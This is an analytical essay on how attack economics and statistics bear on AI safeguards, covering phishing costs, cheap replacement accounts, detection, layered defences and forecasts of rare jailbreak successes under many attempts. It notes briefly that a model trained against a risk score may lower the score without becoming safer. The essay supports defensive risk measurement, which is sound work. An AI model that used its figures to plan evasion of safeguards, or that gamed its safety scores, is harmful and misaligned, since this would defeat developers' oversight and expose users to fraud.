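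The safeguard removes the human expert's profit, so the expert stops and does no harm. It cuts the AI attacker's profit by 62%, but the emails are still profitable. In that case the safeguard prevents 60% of the harm, or less if the AI attacker sends more emails to compensate.

When attempts become cheaper, the success rate an attack needs to break even falls by the same factor. In this model, AI cuts the cost of an email about 19-fold, so to make the attack unprofitable, a developer has to keep its success rate below about 1/19 of the previous break-even rate.

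Safeguards can also make attempts more expensive. If spam filters blocked a domain after one email instead of about 100, the domain would cost $1 per email, and the AI attacker's profit at the median payment rate would fall from $1.58 to 59 cents. Herley recommends such measures because any per-target cost stops an attack from being scalable. They work best against the cheapest attacks. Bulk spam that costs a hundredth of a cent per email and earns twice that would lose money if attackers had to pay one cent more per email.

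Building the tool costs money too. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it takes 260 hours of work, worth $16,120. At the median payment rate, an attacker has to email 10,213 people to earn this back. A safeguard that halved the success rate would raise that number to about 22,400. This would deter an attacker with 15,000 addresses, but not one with a million. The set-up cost is likely to fall, since criminals can share tools and AI models now do much of the programming.

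The model's largest omission is the work between a click and a payment, and Heiding and colleagues say they probably overestimate profits as a result. At the median payment rate, the AI attacker could spend about $2.93 on each click before the profit disappeared. That buys about half an hour of a person's time at the Russian wage. If each click needed an hour of human persuasion, the attack would lose money, much as Herley would expect. If an AI model could do the persuading for a few cents, as in Squire's test, the attack would remain very profitable.

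### Many small targets

An AI attacker's costs still grow in proportion to the number of people targeted, so AI spear phishing is not scalable by Herley's definition. But it can reach many people if each attempt costs little compared with the expected gain. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a personalised email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Suppose an attacker has to email 10,000 people to find one victim. This would cost about $27,000 with human experts and about $1,400 in Heiding and colleagues' model of an AI attacker. At 0.4 cents per email for the text and one cent for the domain, it would cost $140. Many victims who were too rare to be worth finding in 2010 could be worth finding now.

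*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. Attackers used to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, and running the same crude attack on millions of people. Cheap AI labour could let them put a lot of effort into attacking each of many people.

In Carlini and colleagues' simple model, an attack on software is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and learning to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to break than one with ten million, but not 1,000 times easier. Suppose the attacker makes $2 per victim and breaking the smaller program costs $50,000. The attacker would lose $30,000. If AI cut the cost to $1,000, the attacker would gain $19,000 and could move on to thousands of other small programs.

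AI models' mistakes do little to protect victims. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model hallucinated a vulnerability, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. A safeguard that makes 10% of attempts fail would have just as little effect on an attacker with a comfortable profit margin.

They also tested whether a model could search stolen files for things to sell or use for blackmail. They used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company. Having the model read all of them cost $60 to $100, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee, and it found over 600 passwords. A conventional search tool cost $1.50 and found about half as many, with more false alarms. Some of the attacks they tried were still too expensive to run widely in 2025, but they expected prices to keep falling.

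Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, could spread to smaller victims in the same way. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which a language model carries out the whole attack for about $0.70 per run. Gangs at the time preferred large organisations, and the average payout was more than $2 million. An attack that needs no skilled staff could be profitable even if victims pay far less. The $0.70 does not cover breaking into the victim's computer or collecting the ransom.

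Herley advised worrying less about non-scalable attacks when viable targets are rare and hard to recognise. That advice depends on attempts being expensive, so it needs checking against current prices. It still holds for attacks that need a person's time or physical presence, such as looking over someone's shoulder as they type.

### When profit or cost sets no limit

Some attackers don't want money. Carlini and colleagues mention other motives, including curiosity, ideology, disruption, the theft of trade secrets and national security. Herley excludes such attackers from his analysis, and so do Heiding and colleagues, who cite the 2016 spear phishing attack on John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, as an example. These attackers have no break-even success rate, so a safeguard that halves their success rate may halve their successes but gives them no financial reason to stop.

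A hostile government may keep attacking after the attack stops being profitable, but its budget still limits how many attempts it can make. At the costs in Heiding and colleagues' model, $1 million pays for about 364,000 emails by human experts or about seven million by AI. A developer who fears such a government should therefore base the number of attempts in a robustness target on what that government could spend.

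The account also gives little guidance when attempts cost almost nothing. Herley accepts that if attempts were free, attackers would profit from any population with even a few viable targets, so they would have no reason to leave anyone out. Planting content online is nearly free. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studied false news aimed at AI agents that trade on financial markets. Writing and posting one item costs less than a cent, however many agents read it, and the attacker could make about $10 per agent. If a million agents read the item, the attacker breaks even on average when each has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling for it. No realistic improvement in the agents' robustness would make the attack unprofitable.

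Herley doubts that any attack is free. If one were, he writes, people would be asking why there is so little spam. Attackers have to pay for their set-up and find a way to make money from the attack. For planted content, though, these requirements mostly affect whether an attacker starts a campaign, not how many agents it reaches.

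## How detection and layered defences limit a campaign

Detection can stop an attacker whose campaign is still profitable. Suppose a scammer uses an account on a messaging platform, and each message has probability p of deceiving its recipient and probability d of leading the platform to detect the scammer and close the account. On average, the account sends 1/d messages and deceives p/d recipients before it is closed. If p is 1% and d is 0.5%, the averages are 200 messages and two victims. The same calculation applies to attempts against a model's safeguards if the developer closes the accounts it catches.

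Without detection, a scammer who sent a million messages would deceive about 10,000 people. Detection cuts this to an average of two per account, even though the platform misses 199 messages out of 200. About a third of accounts would deceive no one, and 13% would deceive five or more people. Doubling d, the chance of detecting each message, or halving p, the chance that a message deceives its target, would lower the average to one.

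The number of victims also depends on how quickly the platform reviews a case and how many messages the account can send in the meantime. If the account can send another 1,000 messages during the review, the scammer finds ten more victims. If the platform limits new accounts to 50 messages a day and finishes its review within a day, the delay adds half a victim on average.

### What a new account costs

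The scammer can replace a closed account. Suppose a message costs 10 cents to send, 1% of messages succeed, and each victim loses $100. The average profit is then 90 cents per message, so an account that lasts for 200 messages earns $180, and replacing it is profitable if a new one costs less than that. In general, if an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success is worth V, and each attempt has probability d of getting the account closed, replacement stops being profitable once an account costs more than (p × V − c)/d.

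If accounts cost $20, the platform has to catch 4.5% of messages to make replacing them unprofitable, and if they cost $1, it has to catch 90%. If they cost less than 90 cents, closing accounts afterwards can't remove the profit, because even an account that sends a single message pays for itself on average.

Many fake accounts cost little to verify. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to pass the text-message check at registration. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 for X and Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The average across platforms was $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. These prices understate the cost of a working account, because some checks fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts,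 they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another.

Access to AI models can also be cheap. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that sellers exploit sign-up bonuses and start-up credits, then resell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT for far less than the official price.

Identity checks make accounts slower to get, and therefore more expensive. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, one team measures how long it takes to get round these checks after a ban, while another attacks the other safeguards. The attacking testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds the measured delay to their recorded time whenever it would have banned them. At the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour used in the phishing example, a replacement account would have to take about 33 hours to cost $180.

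### Judging whole accounts

To raise d, a platform has to recognise fraud without closing too many honest accounts. This is hard if it judges one interaction at a time. Suppose 1 interaction in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a detector flags 99% of fraudulent interactions and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million interactions, it flags 99 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about 1% of flagged interactions are fraudulent.

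Weak evidence from several interactions can add up to strong evidence about an account. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, so the odds that a given account is fraudulent start at 1 to 9,999. The platform then sees ten interactions from one account, each of a kind three times as common among fraudsters as among honest users. If each interaction gives independent evidence, the platform multiplies the odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049. The odds are now about 6 to 1 that the account is fraudulent, even though each interaction multiplied them by only 3, compared with 99 for a flag from the detector.

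Ten interactions are enough only if all ten look suspicious. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of fraudsters' interactions and 20% of honest users'. Each interaction with the sign triples the odds that the user is a fraudster, and each one without it halves them. It would then take about 29 interactions for a typical fraudster's odds to reach 6 to 1.

Signals that share a cause are also weaker evidence. A crime novelist who asks a model about scams may set off the same classifier repeatedly. If ten signals carry only as much information as five independent ones, the odds reach only 1 to 41. Reviewers can reduce this problem by combining different kinds of evidence. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviews business accounts for signs of hijacking. The agent follows a checklist from human experts and looks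 at the age of linked websites, payment patterns, the page's history and whether an advertiser's behaviour fits the account's past.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested how well detectors find people who misuse a model over several sessions. A detector that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of attacks. A second detector, which recorded the harmful capabilities each user had gathered across all sessions, caught 75.0%. The share of flags that were correct was nearly the same for both.

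In ordinary traffic, most of these flags would still be wrong. If half of the 336 test cases were attacks, the published scores imply that the second detector flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. With one attacker per 10,000 users, only about 1 flag in 500 would be right, so a flag justifies a closer look but not a ban.

An account also has to last long enough for evidence to build up. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) added fake reviews to historical Amazon data. Their method measures how far a product's ratings depart from their usual pattern, without looking at who wrote them, then adds this evidence to the score of every account that took part. As they assigned the same fake reviews to fewer accounts, so that each account posted more, the chance that a manipulating account scored higher than an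 honest one rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to about 80%. The method does not cover attackers who use disposable accounts.

Cheap accounts therefore weaken both detection and bans. In the ten-signal example, a fraudster who abandons each account after five interactions keeps the odds at or below 1 to 41. If an account costs 10 cents, this adds 2 cents to the cost of each message. If an account costs $20, it adds $4, more than the $1 an average message brings in.

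### What honest users pay

Judging accounts requires recording what people do and linking those records, which reduces their privacy somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how missing links limit the company's monitoring of AI agents for actions that go beyond users' instructions. Some requests arrive without an identifier that lasts through the conversation. The monitor still checks these requests, but it can't connect them into a complete record or pause the conversation automatically.

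Platforms will also close some honest users' accounts. If a platform closes accounts when the odds of fraud are 6 to 1, one closure in seven is wrong. If it waits for two more suspicious interactions, the odds rise to 53 to 1 and fewer than 2% of closures are wrong. When p is 1%, waiting adds only 0.02 victims per fraudulent account, so it does little extra harm in ordinary fraud. If a single success could be a disaster, the platform may prefer to act sooner and accept more wrongful closures.

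Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. Successful appeals amount to 0.4% of bans, but that isn't the error rate, because only 3.5% of bans were appealed. About 11% of appeals succeeded, and if the same share of all bans were wrong, about 1.2 million would be mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. The bans also cover many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and one person may have lost several accounts.

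A developer can respond to a suspicious account without banning it. OpenAI makes its model refuse a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and sends some accounts for deeper automated or human review. Stricter blocking still interferes with legitimate work, as OpenAI acknowledged when its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before.

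Attackers can also spread their work over several accounts or providers, so that no single account holds enough evidence to reveal the campaign. Isak and Dressman assume that attackers don't do this, and suggest linking accounts through things that are harder to get many of, such as payment methods and devices. This would mean collecting more data, and people who share a card or a computer could come under suspicion together. To link activity across providers, companies would have to share information about their customers.

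Anthropic expects that it will be harder to judge how dangerous attackers are from what they ask a model to do, and that they will instead be set apart by the software they build around the model to chain the stages of an attack together.

### Several layers of defence

Defence in depth means placing several imperfect defences between an attacker and the target. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how well this works if AI multiplies the number of attempts. Copies of a computer worm all use the same method, so they usually all fail or all succeed against a given target. AI could make many different attempts, so a defence that stops one may not stop the next.

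If an attempt has to pass n layers, and each independently lets it through with probability q, it passes all of them with probability q^n. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q^n)^N, which is the earlier formula for repeated attempts with q^n in place of p.

Each additional layer multiplies the success rate by q, the fraction of attempts it lets through, so a layer that stops 90% of attempts offsets a tenfold increase in their number. Even weak layers help if there are enough of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. Against a million attempts, 200,000 times as many, 25 such layers would do the same. But Lohn points out that every layer may cost money, slow systems down or annoy users.

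### Attackers who learn

Real attackers can build on what has worked. In another of Lohn's models, an attacker tries one layer until it breaks, and that layer then stays broken for that attacker. Each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to detect the attacker, repair all the layers and make the attacker start over.

Lohn considers 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. A layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, so each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the defender detects 5% of failed attempts. On average, an attacker fails 19 times per layer, or 285 times in total. Lohn calculates that the chance of escaping detection 285 times in a row is 0.95^285, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Among 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is then about 4.4%.

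This calculation assumes every attacker fails the average number of times before breaking a layer, but the lucky ones, who fail less often, do most of the damage. If one attacker fails once before breaking a layer and another fails 37 times, they average 19 failures. The first has a 95% chance of escaping detection and the second 15%, so their average chance is 55%. An attacker who fails exactly 19 times has only a 38% chance.

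The correct calculation averages over every possible number of failures. On each attempt, the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and a 95% × 5%, or 4.75%, chance of failing and being detected. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of breaking the layer before detection is therefore 5/(5 + 4.75), or 51.3%. The general formula is q/(1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)), where q is now the chance that an attempt breaks a layer.

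An attacker has to do this 15 times. The chance of doing so is 0.513^15, or about 1 in 22,400, which is 100 times higher than Lohn's figure. On average, about 4.5 of the 100,000 attackers would get through, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. If the defender could also detect successful attempts, that chance would be 87%.

| Defence against 100,000 attackers | Chance of a breach, using the average number of failures | Chance of a breach, averaging over all numbers of failures |
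|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 20 attempts per layer, 5% detection | 4.4% | 99% |
| Detection doubled to 10% | 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |
| Attempts per layer doubled to 40 | 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |
| Layers doubled to 30 | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |

Lohn's main conclusion holds, because doubling the number of layers still cuts the risk from 99% to 0.02%. But his example needs 22 layers, not 15, to get below 5%. By his method, the three ways of doubling the defence are about equally good. With the correct average, doubling the layers leaves about a fiftieth as much risk as either of the others, so a defender should add layers first. However, CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), from the Georgetown research centre where Lohn works, summarises his warning that defence in depth could break down against adaptive attackers who operate at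 large scale.

The 100,000 attackers could all be one person with 100,000 accounts, because an attacker who comes back after being detected counts as a new one. At 10 cents each, the accounts would cost $10,000.

This equivalence depends on Lohn's assumption that the defender repairs every broken layer after each detection. With repairs, an attacker needs about 22,400 accounts on average to get through. If the defender only closes the account, and the attacker remembers how to get past each layer, about 15 accounts are enough. A developer that bans people for using a jailbreak but doesn't fix the weakness is closer to the second case. Lohn leaves out attackers sharing what they have learned, which would raise the risk, and the protection that a repair gives against other attackers, which would lower it.

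### Layers that fail together

All these results assume that the layers fail independently. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* explains why they rarely do (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004). The chance that two detectors both miss an attack is the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance term, which is positive if attacks that evade one detector also tend to evade the other.

In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) represents dependence between layers with a factor f, which multiplies the chance of failure of every layer after the first. Six independent layers that each let through 10% of attempts would together let through one in a million. If f is 5, each later layer lets through half of what reaches it, and the six together let through about 0.3%.

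A common-mode failure, meaning a weakness that every layer shares, can make further layers useless. Suppose 1 attacker in a million finds a method that passes every layer unnoticed. Among 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10%, compared with the 0.02% risk that thirty independent layers had left. Adding more layers with the same weakness won't lower the 10% risk.

Lohn found in 2019 that similarity between attackers helps defenders a great deal, because a defence that stops one attacker is likely to stop similar ones. Defenders would lose some of this advantage if AI made attempts more varied.

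The two defences that score best alone may not make the best pair. Suppose half of all attacks are phishing and half are investment scams. One detector misses 5% of the phishing and 50% of the investment scams, and another does the reverse. Each misses 27.5% of attacks overall, but if their misses are independent within each kind of attack, together they miss only 2.5%. Under the same assumption, two detectors that each miss 20% of either kind would miss 4% together. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each kind of attack, since an overall average can't show whether one covers the other's weaknesses.

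OpenAI trains its model to refuse dangerous biological requests separately from the classifiers that screen for them, in order to "decorrelate" the two. This removes one reason for them to make the same mistakes. But both layers still face the same attacks, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that this alone is enough to make them fail together more often than chance would predict. A developer has to check how often the same attack gets past both layers before multiplying their failure rates to estimate the combined rate.

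## Predicting failures at deployment scale from small tests

Suppose a developer can tolerate one successful attack in 10,000 attempts, and a tester makes 1,000 attempts that all fail. If the true success rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the test rules out only rates above 0.3%. At that rate, a million attempts would produce 3,000 successes. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, and ruling out rates above 1 in 100 million, the limit in the earlier example of a single disastrous success, would take about 300 million.

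Many tests also use only one response per request, although a model can answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they answered once. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

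A classifier judged these answers, and even rare mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to fail within 10,000 answers, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The classifier must have been more reliable than that on Olmo's answers, because it flagged answers to only 18% of the requests, but it may have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

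### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test, based on how close requests come to causing them. It uses each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse two requests in a test, but if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion, the first signals a greater risk of failure in deployment.

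The forecasts cover three measures of risk for a deployment of a given size. The worst-query risk is the highest probability of a harmful response among all the requests. The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response if the model answers every request once.

These measures can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose people send a million requests, each with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. The worst-query risk is only 1 in 100,000, and the behaviour frequency is zero at any threshold above that. But the model will give about ten harmful responses, so the aggregate risk is almost 100%. A developer could not fix this by blocking a few bad requests.

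Jones and colleagues forecast from the ten test requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one request in 100,000, or one in a million, should reach.

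If the elicitation probability of the riskiest request is written as 1 in 10^x, a straight line means that x shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of test requests have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^6, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third, to 2.67, the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 1 in 460. Repeating this step gives about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000 requests and 1 in 15 for the riskiest of a million.

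Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then used small sets of these requests to forecast the results for larger ones. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases.

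Across all the test sizes, including tests of only 100 requests, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

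Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A tester can calculate this probability quickly, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In some cases, the larger set contained a request that worked more than half the time, although the test set had none. The method predicted such a request in 75% of these cases.

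### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives any harmful answer, rather than how often it gives one fixed sentence. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. The original's rate is then a half divided by 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. With this method they could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines methods intended to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

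They also found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the risk. One request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but the riskiest of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. A tester who tries only one wording of each request may therefore learn little about how the model will respond when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst-query risk for the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. The test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts, and because the larger part was only about twice the size of the smaller one.

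*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real users' chatbot prompts that the dataset marked as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum used it to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast made from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050. Both sets came from the same pool, so a change in what users asked for can't explain the error.

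They trace such errors to several causes. Chance affects which requests are in the test, and this alone tends to make forecasts too high. The scores may also follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying cause is a rare kind of request that the test doesn't contain. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 uses a new and effective attack. A test of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment with a million requests would include about ten. If the test misses the attack, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary requests, and the line through them carries no information about the attack.

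Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In an artificial task where users try to extract a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 for one small model. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, so a developer should check it with measurements not used in training.

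### When some requests are harder than others

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens as people send more requests. An attacker may instead repeat one request until it succeeds, and how often this strategy works depends on how success rates vary between requests. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed on average. If every request has a 1% success rate, about 63% of requests will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If one request in ten has a 10% success rate and the other nine never succeed, that share will be about 10%, and more attempts will not raise it above 10%.

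*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, alpha and beta, set its shape, and the average success rate is alpha/(alpha + beta). A small alpha means many requests have success rates close to zero.

The SABER method uses a law that follows from this distribution. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that remain unbroken is approximately N^(−alpha) times a constant. The constant is Γ(alpha + beta)/Γ(beta), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−alpha), which is 0.1 if alpha is 1 but about 0.79 if alpha is 0.1.

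A tester who has measured success within n attempts can use that result in place of the constant:

success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^alpha

Suppose attackers break 40% of requests within 100 attempts, leaving 60% unbroken. If alpha is 0.4, a hundredfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by about 0.16, so attackers break about 90% of requests within 10,000 attempts. If alpha is 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.63, and they break only about 62%.

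| Attempts at each request | Share broken if alpha is 0.4 | Share broken if alpha is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 70% |

To break 95% of the requests, attackers would need about 50,000 attempts at each if alpha is 0.4 and about six trillion if it is 0.1. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small alpha means fast growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

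The test of SABER covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two judges, with 10,000 attempts at each request in every combination. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share of requests on which attackers would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate. The simpler method does badly because it treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

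These predictions extrapolated by a factor of ten, so the table's figures for 10,000 and 100,000 attempts extrapolate further than was tested. The choice of judge also affected the results more than the prediction error did. For one combination of attack and model, attackers broke 97.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other.

The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted curves imply that one method succeeded on about 27% of requests with a single attempt, while a second succeeded on about 15%. The second method overtook the first at 15 attempts, and within 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first. A developer who tested only single attempts would have considered the first method more dangerous, even though the second works better for an attacker who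 keeps trying.

Feng and colleagues also used a simulation to study how a tester should divide a limited number of attempts among requests. With 10,000 attempts in total, they estimated alpha most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. A tester who made 1,000 attempts at each of ten requests would learn a lot about those ten but little about how much requests differ.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations. It implies that every request will eventually succeed, which may be false if some safeguards block certain requests every time. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which a fixed share of requests never succeeds, so the success rate levels off below 100%. But a tester who sees 1,000 failures in a row can't tell whether the request never succeeds or succeeds once in a million attempts.

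Attack success may also grow faster than a fixed alpha predicts. Halder and colleagues show that if a strong attack gives even the hardest request some minimum chance of success on each attempt, the share of requests that have never succeeded eventually shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. With a minimum of 1%, fewer than 1 request in 20,000 would still have failed after 1,000 attempts. They saw this faster decline in a small Llama model but not in a stronger GPT model.

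*Escaping Alignment* (2026) attributes the exponential decline to short lists of test requests. Once attackers have broken every request except the hardest, that one request determines the rest of the curve. The paper also reports that the exponent, which SABER treats as fixed, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. If so, a forecast from a few attempts would be too low. SABER's forecasts do tend to be too low, though Feng and colleagues have not established why. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same bias in an earlier method that fits a distribution to success rates. Its own predictions were more accurate when the results so far determined where further attempts went.

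### One request many times, or many requests once

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues separate two situations that a single success rate can fail to distinguish. In the first, the attacker picks a new request at random for every attempt, while in the second, the attacker picks one request at random and keeps trying it.

Suppose the average success rate is 1% and alpha is 0.1. If attackers try 1,000 different requests once each, the chance of at least one success is 99.996%. If an attacker tries one request 1,000 times, the chance is about 37%, because many requests almost never work.

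A fraudster who needs one particular script is in the second situation. Many fraudsters who want different things are closer to the first, as is a single attacker who would accept any of a thousand useful answers. A developer who measures repeated attempts at a fixed list of requests could therefore greatly underestimate the chance that someone gets a harmful answer.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

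Attempts can also differ in how much computation they use. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation that three kinds of attack used against ten small open models, including running the target, any model that helps the attacker and the judge that checks the answers. Their risk-compute curves show the share of requests that attackers break as they use more computation. From each curve they read off the computation needed to break half of the requests, and they calculate the average risk gained per unit of computation.

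On one model without safety training, all three attacks broke every request within ten attempts, but the most compute-intensive attack needed 6.4 times as much computation as the least intensive one to break half of them. A larger model helped mainly against the most compute-intensive attack. Between the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the computation needed to break half the requests rose 20-fold for that attack and 2.8-fold for the least intensive one, which still broke 94% of requests to the larger version within ten attempts.

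The curves can also cross. Against one attack, a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training was easier to break than the original when little computation was used, but harder when a lot was used. In the safety-trained version, harassment requests took about five times as much computation to break as cybercrime requests. A developer mainly worried about cybercrime would miss this difference by looking only at an average over all kinds of harm.

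All these attacks were cheap. The most expensive took 3 to 10 hours on a graphics card for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. If the card rents for $1 an hour, each request costs 1.5 to 5 cents. This leaves out the cost of replacement accounts and the risk of detection, which may limit attackers on a commercial service much more than the computing cost does.

### Attackers who learn and tests that repeat themselves

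Jones et al. and Feng et al. both assume that attackers don't learn from earlier attempts. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% success rate. Without learning, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 10%. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the rate by 0.1 percentage points, the chance is over 99%. The learning attacker would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in the first ten attempts, so a short test would give little warning.

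A 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues, tested 12 recent defences with attacks tailored to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported success rates near zero. A forecast based on those original tests would have been wrong at any scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues' own tests also leave out tailored attacks.

Near-duplicate requests make a test look larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 test requests are variations on 50 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. If none succeed, the test provides about as much evidence as 50 independent attempts, and rules out only success rates above about 6%. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, one model wrote all 100,000 requests about a given topic from the same instruction, so they may have been less varied than 100,000 independently written requests.

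Test requests may also differ from those real users send. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of requests can be almost identical overall, yet their riskiest requests can differ greatly once the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, then updating the forecast after launch as real requests arrive. This helps with gradual changes but protects less against an attack that spreads within hours, since the developer may not see it until many people are using it.

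### Reporting the attempt budget

Ulurmak and Kurban found that developers use different attempt budgets, judges and assumptions about attackers, which makes their results hard to compare. They recommend that testers report attack success rates at budgets fixed in advance. Otherwise a tester could run 10,000 attempts and publish only the result for the first 100. In the example with an alpha of 0.4, this would lower the reported success rate from 90% to 40%.

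Results at several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per request, would show how quickly the attack success rate rises with more attempts. The tester should say whether the attempts repeat the same requests or use new ones, and whether the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Estimating the judge's error rate matters more as the budget grows, because each extra attempt is another result the judge could misclassify.

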